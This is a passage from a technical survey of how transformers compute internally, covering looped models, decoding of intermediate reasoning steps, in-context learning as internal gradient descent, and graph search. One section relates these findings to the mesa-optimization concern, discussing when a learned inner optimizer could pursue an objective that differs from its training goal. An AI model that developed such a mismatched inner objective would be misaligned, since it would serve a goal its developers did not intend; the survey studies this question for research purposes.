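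The researchers describe this as limited evidence for step-by-step reasoning and do not rule out steps that their tools missed. They used "the" as the comparison token, but all ten digits should rise once the state indicates that a number comes next, so a digit unrelated to the question would have made the test stronger. They also decoded only the last position, whereas Biran and colleagues found intermediate results at earlier words.

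More passes also did little for Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 3.11% with 4 passes to 4.93% with 32, or about 24 more problems out of 1,319, and then stopped rising. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's state settles, so this plateau is unsurprising. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking, so internal passes were a poor substitute for written steps here. But Huginn fails four in five questions about three small numbers, and it may be too weak at arithmetic for its GSM8K scores to be good evidence about what its passes do.

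### Splitting up the benefit of depth

Researchers usually measure what passes contribute by stopping the model early and seeing how much worse its predictions get. But stopping early both reduces the number of times the block runs and gives the output layers a kind of state they may never have received in training. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, tried to separate these effects in Sona, their own mathematics model with 542.8 million parameters. Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two repeated blocks, each run four times.

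Running all eight block applications instead of one lowered the loss on 200 held-out documents by 1.4251 nats (natural-log units). This means the full model gave the correct next token about four times as much probability, as a geometric mean. Dau and colleagues then tested runs that still used eight applications but with less variety among the passes.

| Block applications | Loss in nats | Change from the row above |
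|---|---|---|
| First block once | 2.64 | |
| First pass of the first block, eight times | 1.96 | −0.68 |
| Four passes of the first block, with the fourth repeated to make eight | 2.00 | +0.04 |
| Normal run with both blocks | 1.22 | −0.78 |

By this accounting, 47.9% of the benefit comes from the number of applications and 54.8% from bringing in the second block. Using four distinct passes instead of repeating one does slight harm, contributing −2.8%. At two other checkpoints, this contribution was 0.5% and −0.14%. Dau and colleagues conclude that repeated depth itself contributes about nothing in this model, which they describe as undertrained.

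They also measured how badly the output layers fit the early states. At each stopping point they rescaled all the output scores by a single number, chosen to give the lowest loss. This removed 25.6% of the gap, but that share overlaps with the others, so it can't be added to them.

The −2.8% figure is narrower than the term "repeated depth" suggests. It shows that the model gains nothing from treating its first four passes differently, but not that running the block again is useless. All passes through a block share the same weights, and in the control run each pass appears to work on the state left by the previous one. Newton's rule for 1/0.6 would score exactly zero on this measure because its passes are already identical, even though all of its improvement comes from repetition. In Sona, any such improvement would be attributed to the number of applications. Even after rescaling, four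 passes of the first block gave a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.26 for one pass. Rescaling corrects only one kind of mismatch, so some of the remaining difference may still come from the output layers.

Training with a varying number of passes also trains the output layers on early states. Dau and colleagues trained Sona for another 1,000 steps, stopping each time after a random number of passes between one and eight. The benefit of running all eight passes rather than one fell from 1.3955 nats to 0.1224, and the share of it due to poor scaling fell from 29.9% to 5.1%. The same amount of ordinary training left the benefit at 1.3927 nats. Most of the change came from better early predictions. The loss after one pass fell from about 2.84 to 1.70, while the loss after all eight rose from 1.44 to 1.58. After this training, one pass provided most of the improvement that had previously required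 the later passes. The block's own weights changed too, so it may also have learned to complete its computation in fewer passes.

Huginn was also trained with varying numbers of passes, but it behaves very differently from Sona. Its loss fell by 1.83 nats between one pass and 32, with nearly all of the drop in the first 16, and rescaling accounted for none of it. Dau and colleagues reasonably take this as a real benefit of depth. The architecture probably explains part of the contrast with Sona. Huginn has only two layers before its loop and begins the loop from a random state, so its first passes have to do work that Sona's 16 opening layers have already done. Dau and colleagues measured these losses on written mathematical solutions. A large gain on such text is compatible with the tiny gain on GSM8K, because a written solution spells out its intermediate results and Huginn had to answer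 the GSM8K problems without them.

### Chains of facts

Tasks with known intermediate steps make the passes easier to interpret. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models with a four-layer block on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models had to store the facts in their weights and then combine them, for instance by taking two steps, or hops, from one entity to a second and then to a third. Five percent of the 40,000 facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-hop question.

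A model with a single pass never learned to combine these isolated facts. Models with two or more passes did, and the learning took about 2,000 rounds of training with four passes and 7,000 with two. An ordinary eight-layer transformer also failed, although it performs as many layer computations as two passes through four layers, so the amount of computation does not explain the difference. The eight-layer model could often find the intermediate entity, but nothing in training pushed it to store the second fact in its upper layers, where it would then be needed. Biran and colleagues suspected the same problem in ordinary language models. A second pass solves it by letting the model use the layers that hold the fact a second time.

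Extra passes also helped with chains longer than any in training. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 200 entities and 10 relations. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops, and it reached 24 when they ran it for more passes. When they trained every model on chains of up to 12 hops, the one with six passes reached 14 hops and the one with eight reached 19. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers could not handle any chains longer than those in training.

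An earlier version of the experiment had seemed even more successful because its models answered 80-hop questions, which looked like excellent evidence for a long internal chain. Kohli and colleagues were suspicious and tested a 60-hop example with activation patching. They replaced states one at a time with states from another question, and only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect. The last few relations nearly determined the answer, so the model had learned to guess from them. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that every relation paired each entity with a different one, which removed the shortcut.

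With more passes, the correct answer's lead over its nearest competitor rose to a peak and then shrank, even though the model had already found the answer. This effect is known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues found that training with a varying number of passes slowed the decline.

### When an answer becomes readable

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, examined the timing more closely. He retrained one of Kohli and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models and tested it on 340 new questions. The correct answer typically reached the top of the ranking on the first pass for one-hop questions and on the fourth for ten-hop questions.

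These timings fit a rule of one extra pass for every three hops. A parallel method that doubles the distance covered on each pass fits nearly as well. If its first pass covers two hops, it predicts the observed pass at nine of the ten lengths. Longer chains would distinguish the two, because at 16 hops doubling needs four passes and the other rule needs six. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* uses this kind of difference to identify a loop's procedure, based on whether the loop's settling time stays constant, grows logarithmically or grows linearly with the problem's length.

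The answer appeared abruptly. For chains of three or more hops, the gap between the two highest scores typically widened by 5.8 to 8.0 logits on the pass when the correct answer took the lead. An increase of 5.8 logits multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 330. Lam-Muir calls this jump "ignition". The intermediate entities were not readable through the output matrix on any pass.

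Such a jump is hard to reconcile with gradual refinement. It is less clear whether the jump "lives at the readout", because a chain of lookups produces its last entity only on the last hop, so the answer would appear just as suddenly. In a follow-up, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained linear probes on states from before the jump. The probes identified the right answer out of 40 possibilities 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model. On questions in English-like sentences, their accuracy was 5.6%, barely above the 4.8% expected from the answers' frequencies. Some information about the answer is therefore present early, but far too little to suggest that the model had already computed the answer and only needed to decode it.

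After the jump, the state kept moving, but about 96% of the movement (in squared length) only changed the vector's length. The final normalization removes such changes, so the later passes changed little that could affect the output.

Other looped models do have readable intermediate results. Kohli and colleagues decoded the intermediate entity in their two-hop models, and Lam-Muir notes that *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports the same for another two-hop task. Training seems to affect whether a model's steps are visible, so failing to find them with one decoder is weak evidence that they don't occur.

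### Changing the state between passes

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) combined decoding with interventions. Their models received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to output the node a given number of links from a starting node. The main model had 3.2 million parameters and ran a four-layer block eight times. On eight-link questions, the nodes along the route became readable to linear probes in order, roughly one per pass. A model that made only four passes through a larger block covered several links per pass.

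The logit lens recovered the whole route in only one training run for each number of passes, while probes worked in most runs. Sesodia and colleagues think this may partly explain why Lu and colleagues, who didn't train probes, found so little in Huginn.

An ordinary 32-layer transformer, which performs as many layer computations as the main model, never solved the task with the same training settings. With a lower learning rate, it succeeded in four of five runs. In the example shown, no node beyond the start was readable until about layer 26, and the intermediate nodes and the answer then appeared within a few layers. Models with equal depth and equal success can evidently distribute the computation across their layers quite differently.

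To test whether the looped model uses its state, the researchers copied in the state near the answer position from a run with a different starting node. The model always gave the other run's answer when the swap came after the second pass in two training runs, or after the sixth in a third. The copied state therefore determines the answer, but it might already contain the other run's destination, so the result doesn't show that the remaining passes take the remaining steps. A stricter version copied the state from a run whose cycle had different links. A model that stored only its current node should have continued from that node along the links in its own cycle, but this happened in only one of five training runs. The causal evidence for a simple step-by-step walk is therefore weaker than the probe results suggest.

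Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, changed what a pass does instead of where it starts. They took a similar model that had finished an eight-link walk and applied a trained linear map to its state before one additional pass. Without the map, the pass moved one node further in 48.2% of cases. One map raised this to 99.6%, and another made the pass advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The maps treat each token separately, so they could not look up the next node themselves, and the unchanged block must have done that. Passes that share weights can therefore perform different steps, because the incoming state can determine which of its learned operations the block performs. However, the control did not last, and using the one-node map three times in a row gave the right node only 56.3% of the time.

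Wu and colleagues found a related effect in Ouro-2.6B after fine-tuning it to track a letter as it passed from person to person. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with a trained map and none without one. Copying only the attention patterns of selected heads from the successful runs into the unsuccessful ones restored 248 correct answers, so on this task the map worked mostly by changing which positions the model attended to.

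Another intervention gives extra passes to only some tokens. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) did this with short stories followed by answer options. Updating only the statements needed for the answer helped about as much as updating the whole story, while updating only the irrelevant statements barely helped. This is good evidence that the passes were combining information, because a general improvement in the state's format should not depend so much on which statements were updated.

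### Extra passes and search

Claims of internal search have mainly been about a related design, in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a word. Researchers argued that one such method, Coconut, uses these unwritten steps to explore many paths in parallel on logic puzzles. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) later studied Coconut and another method of this kind, CODI, using GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with six unwritten steps in each model.

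Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the steps short and found that the answers to the logic puzzles almost never changed, even with no steps at all. Coconut had scored 98% on one set of puzzles, compared with 76% for a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly. But when they trained a single model to answer either way, so that both methods benefited from the same data, the advantage disappeared. The extra steps had apparently helped during training but were unnecessary afterwards. This is strong evidence against the claim that the models need them to search, although the researchers point out that the model could still search while reading the puzzle.

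Grade-school arithmetic did require the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a complete known solution from the states for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, if they also allowed numbers from the question. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time. They caution that this is a correlation and that both methods train on written solutions, which may make the states unusually readable.

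Showing that more passes help a looped model, or that its intermediate steps can't be decoded, doesn't settle whether it searches. On Sesodia and colleagues' cycles, every node has exactly one successor, so a model can need many passes without ever having options to compare. Lam-Muir's model answered ten-hop questions without any intermediate entity becoming readable in its output, and if a model did compare options, they might be equally unreadable. Even a readable list of candidates could reflect uncertainty about a single path.

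## Fitting a model to the prompt: optimization found in small transformers

Researchers have found one kind of internal optimization in small transformers and can describe its steps in detail. The model fits a simple rule to the data in its prompt, then uses the rule to make a prediction. The evidence comes from work on in-context learning, a trained model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changing its weights. For example, if a prompt pairs several English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next English word into French.

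One explanation is that the model treats the examples as a small training set. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) hypothesizes that during the forward pass, the transformer builds a loss from the data in the prompt and reduces it by gradient descent. It would adjust the parameters of a second, much smaller model that exists only in its internal states for that prompt. The transformer could compute this loss, unlike the training loss, because the prompt contains the answers.

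### Gradient descent on three numbers

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences generated by a hidden rule. Their items were vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose the prompt is 1, 2, 4, and the small model assumes that each number is w times the one before. The prompt then supplies two training pairs, 1→2 and 2→4, and the squared-error loss is

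L(w) = ½(2 − w)² + ½(4 − 2w)².

Its gradient is 5w − 10. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent replaces w with w + 0.1(10 − 5w). Starting from 0, w becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75, halving its distance from the right value, 2, each time. The prediction for the number after 4 is 4w, so it goes from 4 to 6 to 7 on its way to 8. The least-squares formula gets there at once by finding where the gradient is zero:

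w = (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2.

A single layer of linear attention can take the first gradient step. Linear attention omits the softmax, so the attention weights are just the products of queries and keys. In this example, the first number of each pair is the key, the second is the value, and the latest number, 4, is the query. The attention weights are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the weighted sum of the values is 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40. Multiplying by the step size, 0.1, gives 4, the same as the prediction after one step. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that the same construction works for vectors and for any starting value of w, and that one layer can do it at every position in parallel.

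The construction works only if one position holds both halves of a pair, so an earlier layer has to copy each number to the position after it. The researchers call this token binding, and they found it in their trained models. Linear probes could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, but earlier items much less accurately. When the sequences revealed only part of the underlying state, the probes could recover about four earlier items. This makes sense, since working out hidden information can take more than one observation, as when finding a moving object's speed takes two observations of its position.

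In a workshop abstract with the same title, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as constructing an internal objective and then solving it. Token binding constructs the objective, because the bound pairs determine the loss.

### Several layers

Each additional layer could take another step. After the first step, w = 1 leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the two pairs. Using these errors as the values, a second layer would add 0.1 × (4 × 1 + 8 × 2) = 2 to the prediction, raising it from 4 to 6. But each position in a language model can use only itself and earlier positions, so earlier positions would compute their errors from less data. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore expect a plain stack of these layers to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

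For deep models, they propose a different algorithm that first rescales the query. The least-squares prediction is 10 × (4/5), so the query, 4, must be rescaled to 4/5, or 0.8. The model can approach this value without division if it repeatedly replaces x with x + 0.1(4 − 5x). x starts at 4 and moves to 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2. Once x is close to 0.8, the last layer takes a gradient step with the rescaled query, which multiplies it by 10 and gives about 8.

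This rescaling is called preconditioning. When the inputs are vectors, the 5 becomes a matrix, and preconditioning matters most when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the squared inputs add up to 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent needs a step size below 0.02 to stay stable. Each step then removes less than 2% of the error in the second direction, so reducing that error tenfold takes at least 114 steps.

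The algorithm also complicates the readout claim, that intermediate states decode to better and better predictions. Every layer but the last refines the rescaled query rather than the answer. Decoding the next number from the intermediate states might therefore give nothing useful until the end, even though each of these layers makes progress.

### Evidence from trained models

Von Oswald and colleagues generated each sequence with a new random rule, so a model could not do well by memorizing rules. The clearest result came from the simplest case, a single layer of linear attention trained on pairs that were already bound. After training, its weights matched the one-step construction almost exactly. This is much stronger evidence than a matching error rate, because the researchers could read the algorithm directly from the weights.

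Deeper linear models were harder to interpret. Sixteen numbers per attention head, instead of 3,200, were enough to reproduce the performance of a trained six-layer model. But the researchers could not match this compressed version exactly to their proposed algorithm, so they turned to probes. Linear probes predicted both the next item and the preconditioned query better from later layers than from earlier ones. The first result would appear in any model whose predictions improve with depth. The second is more specific, since there is no obvious reason for a model to compute the preconditioned query unless it is solving a least-squares problem. A stronger test would be to change that vector in a running model and check whether the prediction changes as expected.

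Models with three and seven attention layers also had almost the same error as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively, at every sequence length. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers.

The theory is for linear attention, but standard transformers use softmax attention. To see how much this matters, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the inputs had high enough dimension, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the error. Replacing the first layer did change it. That layer does the token binding and needs softmax to pick out one position.

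The result also counts against a simpler explanation, that the models find the most similar earlier item and copy what followed it. Given the sequence 1, 2, 4, such a model would match the 4 with the earlier 2 and predict 4, not 8. This kind of retrieval relies on the softmax and gets worse as the dimension of the data grows.

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave their sequence models ordinary regression problems, with inputs and answers alternating. The models had not been trained on such problems, but their error fell as they saw more examples. However, they also fitted false pairs. If the task is to double each input, the examples might be 1, 2, 3, 6. The real pairs are 1→2 and 3→6, but token binding joins every number to the next, which adds 2→3. Least squares on all three pairs gives w = 26/14, or about 1.86, instead of 2. The researchers identify such false pairs as one cause of "early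 ascent", an initial rise in error that also occurs in large language models. Adding a trained separator token after each pair considerably reduced the error.

### Gradient descent or something faster

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of up to 16 layers on linear regression. The algorithm that best described a model depended on its depth. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. When the data were noisy, large models' predictions were close to the best possible for that amount of noise.

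The algorithm in the deep models can't be identified from their final predictions, because every good method reaches the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained probes for two intermediate quantities, which in the example above are the sum 10 and the weight 2. In a 16-layer model, the sum became readable around layer 7 and the weight around layer 12. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, so the model did not store these quantities as simply as the hand-built versions do. The order fits gradient descent, which also uses the sum, but it fits equally well with a direct computation that multiplies the numbers in each pair, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squares.

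Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers improve too quickly for gradient descent. They compared a 12-layer model with iterative Newton, which refines an estimate M of an inverse:

M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k) S M(k).

In the example, S is 5, M approaches 1/5, and w is 10M. Because S is a single number here, the update is the same Newton's rule that computed 1/0.6. If M starts at 0.1, both methods begin with w = 1, and Newton's method soon gets closer to the solution.

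| | First value of w | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Iterative Newton | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| Gradient steps needed to match Newton | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Fu and colleagues trained a new readout for every layer, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. Measured in gradient steps, progress grew exponentially, and some single layers advanced by the equivalent of hundreds of steps. The difference was even clearer when the inputs varied 100 times more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations.

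This rules out one ordinary gradient step per layer in their model, but doesn't show that the model runs Newton's method. Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can compute k Newton iterations, one per middle layer. The trained model went three times as fast, so it must be doing something else. They claim only that it uses some method that converges about as quickly as Newton's. BFGS, another fast method, matched the model similarly well. They also note later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitated Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse. The preconditioning that von Oswald and colleagues propose also approximates an inverse, so the two groups disagree less than their descriptions suggest.

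A match between error curves also can't show that the layers correct errors, because adding the fixed terms 1, 0.5 and 0.25 would give w the same values as gradient descent.

### When training finds a descent step

Training does not always find the weights for a gradient step. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved when it does for one layer of linear attention. In their sequences, each entry of a vector rotates at its own rate without changing size. Training leads to exactly one step of gradient descent from zero if the entries of the first vector are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments, and the starting weights have a suitable diagonal structure. When the first vector is always all ones, training generally does not lead to this step, and in simulations the layer seemed to learn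 a preconditioned step instead.

Even when the layer learns a gradient step, its predictions can be poor. If the starting entries come from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the prompt. The ideal step size is one divided by the square of an entry's size, which differs between sequences, but the layer must use one step size for all of them. Training on squared error leads to a step size that suits the largest entries. For a standard normal distribution, this step size is the average fourth power of an entry divided by the average sixth power, or 3/15. The step reduces the loss but leaves it far from the minimum. A single step is enough in special cases, such as when each starting vector has one nonzero entry of fixed size.

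More steps would help, and a looped transformer can take them by repeating the same one. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best weights for a looped linear transformer perform preconditioned gradient descent, with one step per pass. It also proves that training gets close to these weights in a simplified case. In experiments that agree with the theory, models trained with two or five passes kept improving when run for more passes, even on data with different statistics. This suggests that they had learned a repeatable step rather than just a calculation for a fixed number of passes.

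However, the proof restricts the weights to a form that nearly guarantees some kind of gradient descent, so it shows which version training selects but not that training would produce gradient descent rather than another algorithm. The theorem about the best weights also requires very long prompts, about 655 million examples for ten-dimensional inputs and two passes, although the experiments needed far fewer. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that looped linear transformers can run several steps with a reasonable number of examples if the data are well-conditioned, meaning they vary by similar amounts in all directions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the loss guaranteed by Gatmiry and colleagues is no better than a single step can achieve, and proves a stronger bound under which looping beats a single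 layer from the second pass onward.

### The dispute over language models

Most of these transformers were trained only on regression problems or sequences that follow a linear rule, whereas language models learn from ordinary text and develop in-context learning without being trained for it directly. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that little can be inferred about language models from results in the simpler setting.

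Some of their evidence concerns the weights. The hand-built gradient step would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. This isn't very strong evidence, because a model could store the same vectors in a rotated form, making the matrices dense without changing the computation. Shen and colleagues also found that another model's in-context learning stayed about equally good while its weights continued to change during training. This rules out the possibility that the ability depends on one fixed set of weights, but many sets can implement the same algorithm.

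Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the researchers reordered eight examples from a news classification task. They changed more than those of copies fine-tuned with order-dependent methods. Still, the optimizers von Oswald and colleagues found would also depend on order. With token binding, least squares gives 1.86 for the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6 but 0.57 for 3, 6, 1, 2, because the false pair changes from 2→3 to 6→1.

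Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples they put in its prompt and compared the outputs. The ten most likely tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also made much less efficient use of examples. On the news task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, and the researchers describe the latter as comparable to prompting with far fewer.

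These results are good evidence against the broad claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the claim that the model fits a small regression internally. Shen and colleagues tested a narrower version by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, but in von Oswald and colleagues' theory, the model being fitted consists of temporary activations, not a subset of the weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible submodel. They suggest that a language model may recognize a familiar task from the examples and then rely on what it already knows.

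The same architecture can learn both to recognize a process it was trained on and to learn one from the prompt. The two-layer transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* were trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. When the set was small, the models learned to identify which chain had produced the prompt and retrieve its stored probabilities. When it was large, they estimated the probabilities from the prompt with an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. With sets of intermediate size, the models first estimated the probabilities and later switched to retrieving them. The induction head learns from the prompt by counting, without adjusting an initial estimate to reduce its error.

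Recent theory describes in-context learning as a change in weights, but that description alone is not evidence of optimization. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of the prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of its MLP. For example, if a weight is 3 and the prompt changes its input from 2 to 4, the output rises from 6 to 12, just as it would if the weight had doubled instead. Even a prompt of random words has an equivalent weight change, so to count as learning, the change must also reduce a loss on the examples in the prompt. The paper proves that in one simplified setting, the weight change equals exactly one step of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to more realistic models and confirms it in a five-layer transformer trained on regression, but leaves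 language models for future work.

### Optimization in a single layer

If transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem directly should improve them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed one, called the mesa-layer. In the three-number example, it would keep running totals of 10 and 5 and divide one by the other. With vectors, it updates an inverse matrix as each token arrives. A model with one softmax layer for token binding and one mesa-layer outperformed every other model they tested, including standard transformers with seven attention layers.

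A search for iteration could easily miss this kind of optimization. Between the two layers, a decoder would recover the bound pairs but no draft of the answer. After the second layer, it would recover the final prediction. The tests would find no gradual improvement, error correction or repeated operation, which would suggest a direct computation. That description of the procedure would be correct, but the prediction would still come from the value of w that minimizes the loss.

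Whether a formula counts as internal optimization is debatable. Computing 10/5 doesn't compare candidates or measure error, so it doesn't clearly fit the definition of optimization as adjusting something to a criterion that the model represents. If every formula that gives an optimum were an optimizer, taking an average would be one too, since the average of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them. But gradient descent and the formula give the same prediction if the descent runs long enough, so the criterion matters more than the number of steps for predicting what the model will do with a new prompt.

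Conflicting examples can reveal which criterion a model is minimizing without our having to find the steps it takes. Suppose the pairs are 1→2 and 2→6, which imply weights of 2 and 3. Least squares gives w = 14/5, or 2.8, because the larger input has more influence on the fit, while averaging the two weights gives 2.5. A model that consistently predicts as though w were 2.8 is minimizing squared error, or behaving as if it were, but this test can't show how it does so.

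Iteration can also take place inside a layer. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built language models with up to a billion parameters around a new version of the mesa-layer. In each layer, every attention head solves a least-squares problem at every token by conjugate gradient, an iterative method. The solver stops once its answer is accurate enough, so the number of iterations can vary with the text. These models predicted text better than ordinary transformers built on the same base architecture, though the transformers were better at recalling details from the prompt. The solver was written by engineers, so it is not an optimizer that emerged from training, but training determines how the keys and values are computed and therefore what each regression fits.

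### Fitting a regression and pursuing a goal

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their models as a "concrete toy model" of the mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. The models are good evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce an optimizer nobody designed. But that optimizer's objective is the squared error on numbers already in the prompt, which the model's output cannot change. To pursue a goal in the world, a system would have to compare possible actions by their expected consequences, which requires some representation of how the world responds. The regression only fits a weight to past pairs, without any such representation.

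The fitted weight also lasts only as long as the prompt. The next prompt brings new data and a new loss, so the model does not work toward any particular outcome across prompts. Reducing the error on past pairs also usually improves the next prediction, which is what training rewards.

The two objectives can still differ, as they did when the sequence models received regression problems. Pairing every number with the next suited the training sequences, but on 1, 2, 3, 6 it would lead the model to competently minimize the wrong loss and base its prediction on 1.86 instead of 2. A separator token largely fixes this. The mismatch resembles that of the maze agent that learns to look for red things instead of doors. A similar mismatch would be more serious in a system that chose actions by their consequences.

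## Graph search and look-ahead inside transformers

Finding a route through a graph requires a transformer to choose between courses of action, which fitting a weight to its prompt does not. In the usual version of the task, the prompt lists one-way links between nodes, such as A→B and B→C, then names a start and a goal. The model has to output the first node after the start on a route to the goal. If two links leave the start, it has to look further ahead to tell which one to take.

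Route finding is a good test because researchers know the correct intermediate states in advance. For example, they know which nodes lie two links from the start and can look for those nodes at a particular layer. Each prompt can contain a new graph, so the model can't rely on stored facts, which complicate experiments on two-step recall. Researchers can also test a model on routes longer than any in its training. A procedure that repeats one step should still work on somewhat longer routes, while shortcuts that suit the training graphs probably won't.

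### Reachability and search

Suppose two chains leave the start, S→A→B→C→D→E and S→P→Q→R→T→U, and the goal is E. An internal search would treat A and P as candidates, evaluate whether each leads to E, and select A. A model could instead compute the set of nodes reachable from each node, regardless of the goal, and then check whether E is in A's set or P's. Computer scientists call both methods search, but in the second, almost all the work is the same for every goal, and the only evaluation is the check at the end.

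To show that a model searches in the narrower sense, researchers would have to change the candidates' scores and see the choice change, as with the multiple-choice questions. Showing only that a model follows a particular procedure also takes good evidence. The most convincing studies predict which state should appear at which step, intervene at that step, and test the model on longer problems.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

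In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small six-layer transformers on hundreds of millions of generated graphs with up to 41 nodes. They proposed that the models store a set of reachable nodes at each node's position and expand these sets from layer to layer. The table shows how this would work for the two chains.

| | A reaches | C reaches | P reaches |
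|---|---|---|---|
| Links in the prompt | B | D | Q |
| After one merge | B, C | D, E | Q, R |
| After two merges | B, C, D, E | D, E | Q, R, T, U |

In each merge, a position attends to the farthest node in its set and copies that node's set into its own. After one merge, A reaches C and C reaches E, so the second merge brings E into A's set. The reach can so double at each layer, from 1 link to 2, 4 and 8. The last position then only has to find which neighbour of S has E in its set.

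To check this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to see which affected the answer. They then changed parts of the prompt to see what information each important weight depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried all of the route's nodes to the final position. In a model trained on equal shares of short and long problems, this held for 92% to 99% of examples at each length, compared with at most 5% in an untrained model.

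However, the merges don't always determine the answer. The researchers trained another model on random graphs, in which long routes are rare. On problems that required looking five steps ahead, the method found the merges in 88% of examples, but the model got only 26% right. Either something else overrode the merges or the criterion for detecting them is too easy to meet.

Performance on longer problems gives separate support. A model trained on problems with up to 12 steps of look-ahead scored 99% at 13 steps and 96% at 14, then fell to 67% at 16 and about 50% from 17 onwards. If the model had doubled its reach at every layer, it would have looked much further ahead. Saparov and colleagues found that many merges joined sets smaller than the largest available, which makes sense because training never rewarded a longer reach.

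Larger graphs were much harder to learn. With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size rose from 8 to 50 nodes. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, the number of examples a model needed had no clear relation to its size, across models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters. Letting a model write out its exploration node by node reduced the number of layers it needed, but large graphs remained difficult. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

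A layer can sometimes more than double its reach. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer on graphs whose links run both ways. If each position stores the nodes within d links, attention can match two positions whose sets overlap, which may be up to 2d links apart. Copying the second position's set adds another d, so reach triples with each layer, and L layers can handle any graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart. They also proved that 3^L is the limit when the weights are nonnegative.

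A transformer with enough layers to run an algorithm may still fail to learn it. Ordinary two-layer transformers were almost perfect on random 20-node graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. Connected nodes in those chains are at most nine links apart, which is within the theoretical limit for two layers. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut that predicts a connection when both nodes have many links. They show that training rewards this shortcut when the graphs include connected nodes too far apart for the model to handle. When they removed such graphs, both simplified and ordinary transformers learned the algorithm. Even then, the models computed reachability for every pair of nodes at once, without having a goal or choosing among routes.

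### Working backward from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a different procedure in a six-layer model trained on trees with 16 nodes. The model had to give the route from the root to a chosen end node, and did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

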